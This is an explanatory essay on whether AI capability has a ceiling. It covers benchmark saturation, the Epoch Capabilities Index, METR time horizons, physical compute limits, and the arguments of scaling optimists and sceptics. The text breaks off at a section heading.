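# Whether AI Capabilities Have a Ceiling, and What Rapid Model Releases Do to the Products Built on Them

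## What a ceiling on AI capability would be, and how progress is measured

A ceiling on artificial intelligence (AI) would be a level of capability that AI systems cannot exceed. It might apply to every possible system, or only to one kind, such as those that run on silicon chips. A plateau is a period in which capability stops rising, or rises much more slowly, for whatever reason. Both have become practical concerns because AI models have improved so quickly. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete programming tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours. Developers now replace their strongest models within months and sometimes weeks, so a firm that builds a product on one of them is implicitly betting on how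 long this progress will continue.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at its date. Nearly all current frontier models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first pretrain the network by having it predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing and adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer.

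The last ingredient is the extra computation a model can use after training, to work through a problem at length before it replies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released the first of these "reasoning models" in September 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, estimates that reasoning models have since improved more than twice as fast as other models.

Scaling a model means increasing its parameters, training text and computation. Researchers count training computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Effective compute also accounts for better algorithms, which get the same result from fewer operations. It is the physical computation multiplied by the algorithmic gain. If a training run uses ten times as much computation, with a method that needs only a third of the operations, its effective compute is thirty times larger.

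### Whether a limit exists, where it lies, and whether progress will reach it

People arguing about a ceiling on AI capability often treat three separate questions as one: whether a limit exists, how far it is above today's systems, and whether progress will stall before reaching it.

Someone can be certain that AI capability has a limit and still expect machines far more capable than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that such machines would be catastrophic, hold both views. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they agree that intelligence is not a simple quantity and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But they see no reason for the limit to be near the human range. They point out that human intelligence has plenty of limitations too, and humans still far surpassed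 chimpanzees.

Evidence about whether progress is stalling settles very little about ceilings. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks of 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reported in November that it had seen no major obstacle in algorithms, computation or data to continued progress over the next 12 months. METR added that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the review and that it was not confident in the conclusion. Even a confident conclusion would cover only one company for one year, and it would be equally true whether the limit lay just above the level reached by the end of 2027 or a thousand times higher.

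### Where progress could stop

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that could eventually halt a process in which AI systems help to build their own successors. These ceilings apply just as well to slower progress under human direction.

The highest ceiling is the limit of intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn facts about the world, and it would face chaotic systems it could not predict. It could also lose games that start out unbalanced. For example, a perfect chess player with only a king would lose to a competent amateur with a full set of pieces. Below this is the limit of intelligence per unit of resource, which would hold even with the best possible hardware and algorithms. Ord gives the example of an intelligence that needed a galaxy's worth of energy. It would take a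 very long time to achieve, because the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars and expansion beyond it would be slow. These two limits are the fully inherent ones, since no redesign could avoid them.

Hardware and algorithm limits apply only to a particular kind of system. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows per unit of resource, and a different sort of computer would lift that ceiling. Likewise, the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same computation. Ord worries that because much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, performance may plateau where no such check exists, even with unlimited effective compute. In a recent result consistent with this worry, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs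 useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That result shows what models could do in late 2026, but it doesn't establish a permanent limit on the method.

Limits of training data are not inherent in machines. Ord has in mind knowledge that people rarely or never put into words, and knowledge that depends on context. For example, few documents record what an experienced nurse notices in a patient's colour before she can say why. Developers could in principle collect such data, though this would take money and time. Finally, progress may stall early because of some weakness in the system that starts the process. Ord argues that a fixed model that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffolding (the prompts, tools and control code around it) will probably find some improvements and then run out of them, because the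 model underneath stays the same. The cause of this last kind of plateau can be removed, though developers may not quickly find a way to do so.

How capable an AI system could become depends on which of these limits stops its progress. Ord complains that discussions of self-improving AI sometimes assume, without saying so, that improvement ends only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then attribute something like omniscience to the resulting system. A process that stopped at the limits of neural networks would produce a much more ordinary machine, and two projects that started from different designs might stop at different levels of capability.

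Growth can also slow without reaching a ceiling. Each round of improvement takes time: seconds to redesign a scaffold, months to design better pretraining, decades to replace the machines that print the most advanced chips. Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can shrink these intervals towards zero. Once the intervals stop shrinking, growth that had been accelerating would settle into a steady exponential. The resulting bend in the curve would not indicate how high it will eventually go.

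The usual model of growth towards a ceiling is the S-curve, or logistic curve. If A is capability and K is the ceiling, capability grows at a rate of kA(1 − A/K), where k is the growth rate without a ceiling. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, capability grows at 99 per cent of the exponential rate, and at half the ceiling it grows at half that rate. The early part of an S-curve is therefore nearly identical to a true exponential. METR does not fit a logistic curve to its own data because, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, tiny differences in the early data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

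### Why a test with a top mark cannot register an unlimited rise

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right, so it cannot exceed 100 per cent. Once the best models all score close to the maximum, the benchmark can no longer be used to tell them apart, which researchers call saturation. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years.

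Epoch's figures imply that a model at 140 on its capability scale should score about 25 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and a model at 150 about 72 per cent. The same formula gives expected scores of 99.4 per cent at 170 and 99.9 per cent at 180. Both pairs of models are ten points apart in capability, but the gap in their scores falls from 47 percentage points to about half a percentage point, which a few faulty questions would be enough to hide.

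The scores therefore trace an S-curve over time even if capability rises in a straight line indefinitely. The curve flattens because the test has a maximum score, but on a chart of benchmark results this is easy to mistake for a ceiling on capability. A test on which every model scores zero hides progress just as much.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI addresses saturation by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted the statistical model behind the index to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks; the index Epoch AI now publishes uses 41 benchmarks. Suppose one AI model has been tested only on an easy benchmark, another only on a hard one, and several others on both. The scores of the models tested on both show how much harder the second benchmark is, so the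 first two models can be placed on the same scale.

The calculation uses a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and a steeper slope makes the score rise faster around that point. A statistical fit estimates all the C, D and α values together. The fit does not use release dates or figures for computation, so if the index rises steadily over time, the calculation did not assume that trend.

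The fit determines only relative positions, so Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. On that scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, is at about 126, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, is at about 162. Only differences between index values are meaningful. Epoch AI states that the index has no maximum, but in practice it depends on a supply of hard tests, because Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its test scores fall between 10 and 90 per cent. A model that scored above 90 per cent on every test would receive no index value.

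Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot really capture what a model can do. Claude models did better than their index value predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Developers can also train towards particular benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, points out that the index takes each model's best result on a benchmark across different settings. The index therefore leans towards what a model can do at its best.

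### The time horizon

METR measures AI capability in a unit that is easy to picture, the time a skilled human takes to do a task. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in that unit, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR assembled more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can score. For most of them, it paid skilled professionals to do the work and took the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. It runs each AI model on every task, normally six times, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success.

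The 80 per cent horizon comes from the same curve. METR (2026) gives it as the 50 per cent horizon multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β), where β is the steepness of the curve. For a model with an eight-hour horizon at 50 per cent, the 80 per cent horizon is two hours if β is 1 and half an hour if β is 0.5.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, though many readers take it for the length of time an AI can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times used for comparison are those of a capable newcomer, not someone who already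 knows the project. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tasks with clear-cut scoring make models look more capable than they are, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work.

A time horizon measured in hours has no maximum, but the supply of long tasks runs out. METR can't set an upper bound on a model's ability unless the model fails some tasks. Lee reports that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that its suite gave unreliable results above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the November update, which added far longer and more open-ended tasks. Even a suite with no upper limit would leave some abilities unmeasured. Ord observes that an infinite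 time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kind of tasks METR sets, and that a system could reach it while lacking creativity or the ability to keep learning.

The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that capability on the combined scale accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so the same progress is linear in ECI points and exponential in hours. Ord finds the same ambiguity in chess, where computers have improved linearly in rating points and exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A complete halt in underlying capability would flatten both curves, but whether progress is "exponential" or "slowing" can depend on which measure is used.

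### Three views of the ceiling

Some people think no ceiling on AI capability is in sight, because more computation and better algorithms have kept raising it and nothing known about minds or machines puts the limit near the human level. They expect AI to surpass human ability in most intellectual work and to continue well past it.

Others think current methods are approaching a plateau, because models that learn mainly from text and exercises with checkable answers lack abilities that more of the same training will not provide. They generally expect a different kind of system to go further eventually.

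Another view is that mathematics and the world limit what AI can achieve, whatever method is used, because some problems have no efficient solution, some events can't be forecast far in advance, and experiments take time to run. On this view, a far more intelligent system may be possible but still achieve less than its intelligence would suggest.

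## The view that no ceiling is in sight

Most people who see no ceiling ahead mean that AI will not stop improving at around the human level. Hardly any of them claim that it could improve for ever. Their reasons fit together into an argument with four premises:

- The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence is physically possible in a small object with a modest supply of power.
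- Natural selection did not optimise the brain for thinking. The brain also had to fit through a birth canal, and it evolved in animals that had no use for physics or long division.
- Machines escape several of the brain's limits. Developers can make them larger, run them faster and copy them exactly.
- AI models have kept improving as developers trained them with more computation, and no bend in that trend has appeared.

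The conclusion is that any ceiling on AI probably lies well above human ability, and that AI will probably surpass humans. The premises about brains and machines concern what is possible in principle. Only the premise about the trend bears on whether today's methods will get that far, so someone can accept the others and still expect language models to stall.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024 that he had a "strong instinct" that "there's no ceiling below the level of humans" (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He reasoned that people can understand the patterns in the world, so larger models with better training should at least match human understanding. He guessed that the ceiling's height above human level depends on the subject. Biology is so complicated that each specialist understands only a small part of it, which leaves a lot of room for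 something smarter. In materials, or in conflicts between people, the best possible answer may be only a little better than what people already find. He compared this to the limit on how clearly anyone can hear speech.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the view its slogan when he posted "there is no wall" on X on 14 November 2024. Business Insider's *Sam Altman says 'there is no wall'* (2024) read the post as a reply to fears that new models were hitting a performance limit. Altman offered no argument, and Windows Central pointed out that he had not directly addressed the claims about OpenAI.

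Both men sell AI models, and their companies benefit when investors believe progress will continue. But the same view is common among people who want AI development stopped. *The Problem*, published by MIRI, the research institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lists "There isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities" as its first key point and predicts human extinction unless governments intervene. The blogger at Bayesian Investor disagrees with MIRI about how hard it would be to make superhuman AI safe, and doesn't want a halt, yet calls the sentence about the ceiling an important truth.

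Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, is more cautious. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he would not be surprised if language models beat human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, but also would not be surprised if they only became cheaper and somewhat better. He knows of no physical law that would stop them, but he expects something fundamental to get in the way of exponential growth, though he has "no earthly idea what that limitation will be". He published this a week before he joined Anthropic.

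### What the brain shows

Scientists' brains show that matter can be arranged to do science on 20 watts. Anyone who claims that machines can't reach the human level, even in principle, would have to name something neurons do that no other material could.

MIRI draws on evolution to argue that AI can exceed the human level. Humans are a young species, and they are bad at some abilities that science depends on, such as mental arithmetic. The birth canal limited the growth of the brain, because a wider one would have made walking upright harder. An AI developer who wants ten times as much computing power can sometimes just connect ten times as many chips. MIRI concedes that this isn't always trivial, though it is easier than evolving a wider pelvis.

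Speed is the other big difference. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that if it took a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike, a machine whose transistors switched a billion times a second could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. The result depends on their assumed figure of a thousand, which they say is not a prediction of what it would take to simulate a real neuron in all its chemistry. Thinking faster is also different from thinking better, since a mediocre chess player with a year for each move would still miss ideas that a grandmaster sees at once.

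The ability to copy a model may matter more than its speed. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that the computers used to train one powerful model could later run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies of a model no smarter than a good engineer would do far more engineering than any firm does now. So even if a single system could not exceed human ability, a group of them could still outproduce people.

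Evolution may have left less room to improve the brain than MIRI supposes. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports research suggesting that adding neurons, or making them exchange information faster, would soon run into physical limits. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, traces these limits to a link between information, noise and energy that holds at the level of thermodynamics. The magazine's companion piece, *The Physical Limits to Genius*, adds that they would remain even if evolution or surgeons solved the birth-canal problem. But the limits come from neurons and the noisy chemical signals between them, which a machine built from transistors doesn't have.

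MIRI also cites how quickly computers surpassed people at the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and could beat any human within three days, without using any human games. Machines should pass through the human range this quickly if it is a narrow band on a long scale.

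In many other fields, computers took decades to get from mediocre human performance to that of the best humans, according to data from the researcher Katja Grace discussed in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). Grace agrees that human brains are nearly identical compared with other possible brains, which might suggest that machines would cross the whole human range quickly. But she argues that people would differ noticeably in performance however hard it was to improve a brain, so their differences are a poor guide to the engineering effort. Her data concern the pace of progress and give no reason to think that machines stop at the human level. They do mean that an AI that has just passed the average person may still be a long way from passing the best.

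### How much room physics leaves

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, estimates how far AI is from those limits. It measures the distance in effective compute, which counts better software, better chips and more chips in the same unit. The estimate leaves out human obstacles such as regulation.

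The firmest part concerns energy. Under Landauer's limit, erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for roughly 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes two numbers and outputs one, so it erases at least 8 bits, and intermediate steps erase a few more. Davidson and colleagues round the total to 10 erasures per FLOP, which gives a maximum of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Chips in early 2025 achieved about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which is below that maximum by a factor of 3 million, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

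Current chip designs can cover only part of that gap. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that these designs have room for about a 200-fold improvement, a little over two orders of magnitude, and the rest would need a different kind of hardware. But Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information, so a reversible computer, whose steps could all be run backwards, might beat it if anyone can build one.

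In the same paper, Davidson and colleagues put all the learning in a human lifetime at 10²⁴ FLOP. If that learning takes 30 years at 20 watts, the brain gets about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. That is about five times as efficient as the chips, but more than 500,000 times below the Landauer figure. Nobody knows how many FLOP a brain's activity is equivalent to, so the comparison could be out by several orders of magnitude, but even a large error would leave the brain below the Landauer figure.

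Software accounts for the largest share of the total and has the weakest support. Davidson and colleagues start from GPT-6, which did not yet exist. They assume that OpenAI would train it with 10²⁹ FLOP, because they expect the jump in compute from GPT-4 to GPT-6 to match the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That is 100,000 times the figure for a human brain over a lifetime. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, matching the brain's efficiency would save five orders of magnitude. They then add 4 to 12 more, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, the material they learn from could be much better, and the brain's own methods could presumably be improved. They take 13, the midpoint of the resulting range of 9 to 17.

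Almost every step here is a guess. The authors acknowledge that an operation in GPT-6 might be worth more or less than one in a brain. The added 4 to 12 orders of magnitude come from a separate, then unpublished estimate by Davidson. The result also depends on the starting point. If the authors had assumed a GPT-6 with a hundredth of the computation, the supposed waste would have been two orders of magnitude smaller, even though the best possible software would have been the same.

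Energy limits the number of chips. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity at the time, and Davidson and colleagues think this share could perhaps grow 100-fold, while solar power on Earth could raise total energy capture about 3,000-fold. They count the combined 300,000-fold increase as about five orders of magnitude. Capturing the sun's whole output from space would add about nine more.

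The table adds up their central estimates. The last column is simple arithmetic and assumes effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a rate chosen only for illustration.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Running total | Years to use up the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Better chips | 6 | 19 | 16 |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 5 | 24 | 20 |
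| More chips, with all the sun's output | 9 | 33 | 28 |

Davidson and colleagues call the paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions, but the broad result doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Eleven orders of magnitude would remain even with their lowest figure for software, only the two orders available from current chip technology, and no growth in energy use. The estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of tens of billions for the limits of physics to lie just above today's systems.

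However, increasing effective compute by 24 orders of magnitude would not make a system 10²⁴ times as intelligent, and it is unclear what that would mean. If each tenfold increase added less capability than the one before, a system could be far below every limit in the table and still barely improve.

### Why a distant limit could arrive soon

Exponential growth can cover a factor of 10²⁴ within decades. Fifteen-fold annual growth adds about 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, so it would cover 24 orders in about 20 years, and using all the energy of the sun would extend that by only another eight years. At threefold growth, the 24 orders would last about 50 years. So a person could believe that the ceiling is astronomically high and still expect AI to reach it within the lifetime of people now at school.

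These times assume that growth never slows, which is hard to believe given how much would have to be built. After the first 100-fold increase, AI chips would be using 10 to 30 per cent of the world's present electricity. Each further step would need new power generation, and the 3,000-fold increase in the estimate would require an energy system far larger than today's. Software can improve without this construction, so Davidson and colleagues treat an explosion in software alone as a separate possibility. They also say that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reached a physical limit.

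### The record of predicted walls

Amodei's confidence comes mostly from having seen many such predictions fail. When he joined the Chinese technology company Baidu in 2014 to work on speech recognition, the common view was that the field lacked the algorithms it needed. He tried larger networks, more data and longer training, and the systems kept getting better. Later he heard that models might master grammar but never meaning, then that they could write a sentence but not a coherent paragraph, then that they would run out of data or couldn't reason. Each time, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, either researchers found a way around the problem or scaling itself got around it.

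He also has a guess, which he calls pure speculation, about why this keeps happening. Language contains a few very common patterns and a long tail of rarer, more complicated ones. A tiny network learns that a sentence needs a verb, a slightly larger one learns which verbs make sense, and a still larger one learns how paragraphs are structured. If the patterns become rarer smoothly, each increase in size lets the network learn some more of them, and improvement has no obvious stopping point. He thinks progress could still stall if model size, training time or data stopped growing, much as a chemical reaction ends when one ingredient runs out.

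Between about 2018 and 2021, Carlini thought language models were fun toys with no practical use, even after the release of GPT-3. He thought it obvious that training a model to predict the next word would never produce coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs. By 2025 he was using the models heavily in his own research, and wrote that he had been clearly and obviously wrong.

He considered several other proposed limits. One was that language models could not learn from a handful of examples, but OpenAI's o3 solved ARC-AGI puzzles from fewer than four, at great expense. Another was that models could never do better than their training data, but researchers then trained models on the games of weak chess players and got stronger play than any in the data. A third was that a model performs a fixed amount of computation for each word and so cannot reason through many steps. Models that write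 out their reasoning get more computation by producing more words. He thought only one limit might hold, which was that models can't produce new knowledge, although he found it hard to define "new" exactly. Ten months later, Amodei wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the field, has a better claim to have been partly right. In *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, Marcus (2025) said he had warned for nearly three years that adding more data and parameters would eventually stop improving the models and would not stop them from making things up. His main evidence in February 2025 was that GPT-5 had not appeared after what he took to be two and a half years of work. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. It scores well above GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Claude Fable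 5 has since scored higher still. But Marcus's forecast was about pure scaling, and much of this progress came from reasoning models, which developers train differently. He also had a point about models making things up. A month after Marcus's article, Carlini complained that Claude kept finding spelling and grammar mistakes in his draft that weren't there.

The best-known scare came in November 2024, when TechCentral's *Trouble ahead?* (2024) carried an agency report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that Orion, a large new OpenAI model, had not performed as well as the company wanted. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* cites anonymous employees who said one reason was that OpenAI had trained Orion on text written by earlier models, which made it too similar to them. By the end of the month, the idea that AI had hit a wall had spread well beyond AI researchers. The Economist's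 *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang dismisses fears that AI has hit a wall* describes Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, raising the question at his firm's annual conference. Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, concluded that there was mounting evidence that the era of exponential AI growth might be ending.

The reports about Orion seem to have been accurate. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and Carlini judged it only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark. But it was wrong to conclude from one disappointing model that rapid progress was over. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model two months before the scare, and the faster progress came from reasoning models. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left by then, may have understood the situation best. He predicted new methods rather than a halt when he said that the age of scaling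 was over and that the field was back in an age of "wonder and discovery".

This record is weaker evidence than it looks because it contains only doubts about the one approach that kept working. Other approaches to AI did reach limits. Carlini recalls that researchers once expected expert systems, which reason with hand-written rules, to lead to general intelligence, and that support vector machines, an older kind of machine learning, ran into a hard limit. Optimists have also been badly wrong. In the 1970s Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Someone who had rejected every predicted limit since then would often have been wrong before neural networks began to succeed.

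### How much the argument proves

Taken literally, "no ceiling" is false. Raye's *Universal Limits on Intelligence* lists several bounds on all computers. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a larger computer takes longer to move information across it. Other results in physics limit the number of operations per second and the amount of memory. Davidson and colleagues are themselves estimating where such limits lie. The premises do support the claim that nothing special happens at the human level. Yudkowsky and Soares, who grant that AI has limits, need only that claim for their argument.

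The lack of a visible slowdown is also weaker evidence against a nearby ceiling than people tend to assume. Suppose someone starts with even odds between a ceiling close above today's models and one far above them, and believes that a close ceiling had a three in four chance of causing a visible slowdown by now, and a distant one a one in four chance. Seeing no slowdown should then shift the odds to three to one in favour of the distant ceiling, which is a real but modest update. The same observation barely shifts the odds between a distant ceiling and no ceiling at all, because steady growth is expected at this stage in either case.

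Amodei doesn't really dispute this. He told Fridman that there is "nothing but inductive inference" behind the expectation that the next two years will resemble the last ten. Before AI reached the human level, he said, good data could run out, models could need a new architecture, or they could stop improving for a reason nobody understood, though he would bet against most of these. In *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, he says that he sees no levelling off but that "it could stop at any time". His later essays include the same caveat. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, says that another year or two of the scaling laws would probably produce models smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields, if the laws continue to hold. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the end was close, by which he meant that such models would soon arrive, not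 that progress would plateau.

Lockwood, an engineer who works on supercomputers, thinks that Amodei is reinterpreting scaling laws so that they still hold, as people did with Moore's law, the rule about how fast computer chips improve. Amodei's own descriptions partly support this. In 2024 he described scaling mainly as larger networks, more data and longer training. By 2026 his formula was more computation and more "training tasks", which include reinforcement learning. He had already told Fridman, though, that newer kinds of training followed similar laws. Even so, if every new method counts as scaling once it works, "scaling has never failed" is close to being true by definition. Scaling's record would still be evidence that AI as a whole keeps improving, but much weaker evidence that any particular method will.

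Progress could also slow for reasons other than a ceiling. Carlini's example is the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget grew about 40-fold in seven years, and people walked on the moon. Within a few more years that share had halved, and it never recovered. An observer in the mid-1960s could easily have predicted bases on Mars, and no law of physics ruled them out. Language models have also improved largely because companies spent more on them. A large training run cost tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and tens of millions five years later. If investors lose patience, progress could stall far below any limit.

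Governments or developers could also slow AI progress on purpose. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that developers must slow down. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legal speed limits. If such limits are adopted, slower progress in 2027 would not be evidence of a ceiling.

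Some people think uncertainty about the ceiling is a reason to plan for very capable AI. A set of principles drawn up at Asilomar, California, in 2017 included advice to avoid strong assumptions about upper limits, because experts did not agree. Conn (2017), in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, asked researchers what they thought of this principle. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, compared it to cryptography, where engineers prepare for the worst case and lose little if it never comes. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed that nobody should make unjustified assumptions, but worried that the principle would draw attention away from nearer problems such as job losses. Yampolskiy's approach is reasonable for safety planning, but it doesn't help estimate where the ceiling is.

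In reply to the sceptics, Carlini grants that anyone who claims a machine can do everything a person can should have to show it. But once researchers have shown a trend across six orders of magnitude, he suspects that the burden of proof falls on anyone who says it will not last for another three. He used to believe that language models were like a tower built to reach the moon, where each new floor brings the builders closer but no number of floors will get them there. He gave up the comparison because physics explains why such a tower must fail, and nobody has found a similar law for language models.

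## The view that current methods are approaching a plateau

People who expect AI to plateau doubt the methods developers use now, though they can accept everything the optimists believe about brains, transistors and the limits of physics. Language models learn mostly by imitating human writing and then by training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Those who expect a plateau think these methods will yield less and less, either because the inputs they need are getting scarce or because the methods never produced certain abilities. Some also doubt that AI can overcome these limits by doing AI research itself.

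### What the AI100 panel concluded

Every five years, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project, asks a panel of experts to assess the field. The third panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, published its report on 10 November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's 12 takeaways. In the takeaway on scaling, the panel attributes the main advances in generative AI since 2021 to increasing computation and data. It warns that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints", and that the frontier is shifting towards reasoning and towards computation used while a model answers.

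According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel's reasons are that good unused data is getting scarce and the computing power behind the strongest models has become too expensive. The panel expects the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models, and longer reasoning. Developers had hoped models could write their own training text, but according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 1 Research Development* (2026), such synthetic data is still not replacing real data in pretraining.

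The report supports a fairly narrow claim, that larger pretraining runs on more text can't remain the main source of progress. Its takeaways don't forecast stagnation, although the headline on Constantin's article describes scaling as "running out of road". In the last takeaway, the panel expects the next five years to be as surprising as the past five if the current pace continues. The shift towards reasoning had also begun two years earlier, and progress sped up afterwards.

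Stanford HAI, the institute that runs AI100, also publishes an annual survey of AI. The first finding in its *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) is that "AI capability is not plateauing" but accelerating. The report cites SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark on which the best score rose from 60 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in a year. This finding is compatible with the AI100 panel's report, because the panel was discussing the inputs to one method and the AI Index was discussing results. But most sceptics would expect current methods to do well at coding, and this benchmark is now close to saturated.

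Expert judgement about scaling also has a poor record. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Wooldridge, says the talk will revisit the 2021 panel's predictions and raises the question of why the field's insiders underestimated how far developers could scale the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The new panel seems aware of the problem, since it warns that its own report will be out of date before anyone reads it.

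### Abilities that text may not supply

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, however large they get, partly because text captures so little of the world. In talks he has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data by sight as the largest models are trained on in text, roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. The estimate for the child is based on 16,000 waking hours at about 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerves. From this the child has learned how things fall and how to pick up a cup, which people rarely write down.

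*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) sets out LeCun's alternative, a system with a "world model". The model would learn to predict how a scene will change, in a summary form that leaves out unpredictable details. The system would plan by trying out actions in the model before taking them.

He also has a mathematical argument against producing an answer one fragment at a time. Suppose each fragment has a probability e of introducing an error that can't be corrected. An answer of n fragments is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, that is 37 per cent after 1,000 fragments and less than 1 per cent after 5,000. The formula is right, but it assumes that errors are permanent, and reasoning models can notice a mistake and go back. METR's time horizons could hardly have grown from seconds to hours if errors had accumulated at a fixed rate and couldn't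 be repaired. His argument about perception has held up better. Good results in mathematics and programming don't count against it, because those subjects are already expressed in symbols.

Gary Marcus has argued since long before ChatGPT that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and are unreliable on cases that don't. In his view, more data widens the range of cases they handle well but leaves them unreliable outside it. He favors hybrid systems that combine neural networks with software that follows explicit rules.

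Marcus is hard to refute with recent results in mathematics. When a language model proposes a proof and a rule-based program checks every line, the combination is roughly the kind of hybrid he recommends, though his opponents would call it a language model using a tool. Whether current methods have plateaued therefore depends on which methods count as current. Similarly, the claim that scaling never fails depends on what counts as scaling.

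### Why copying may be easier than discovering

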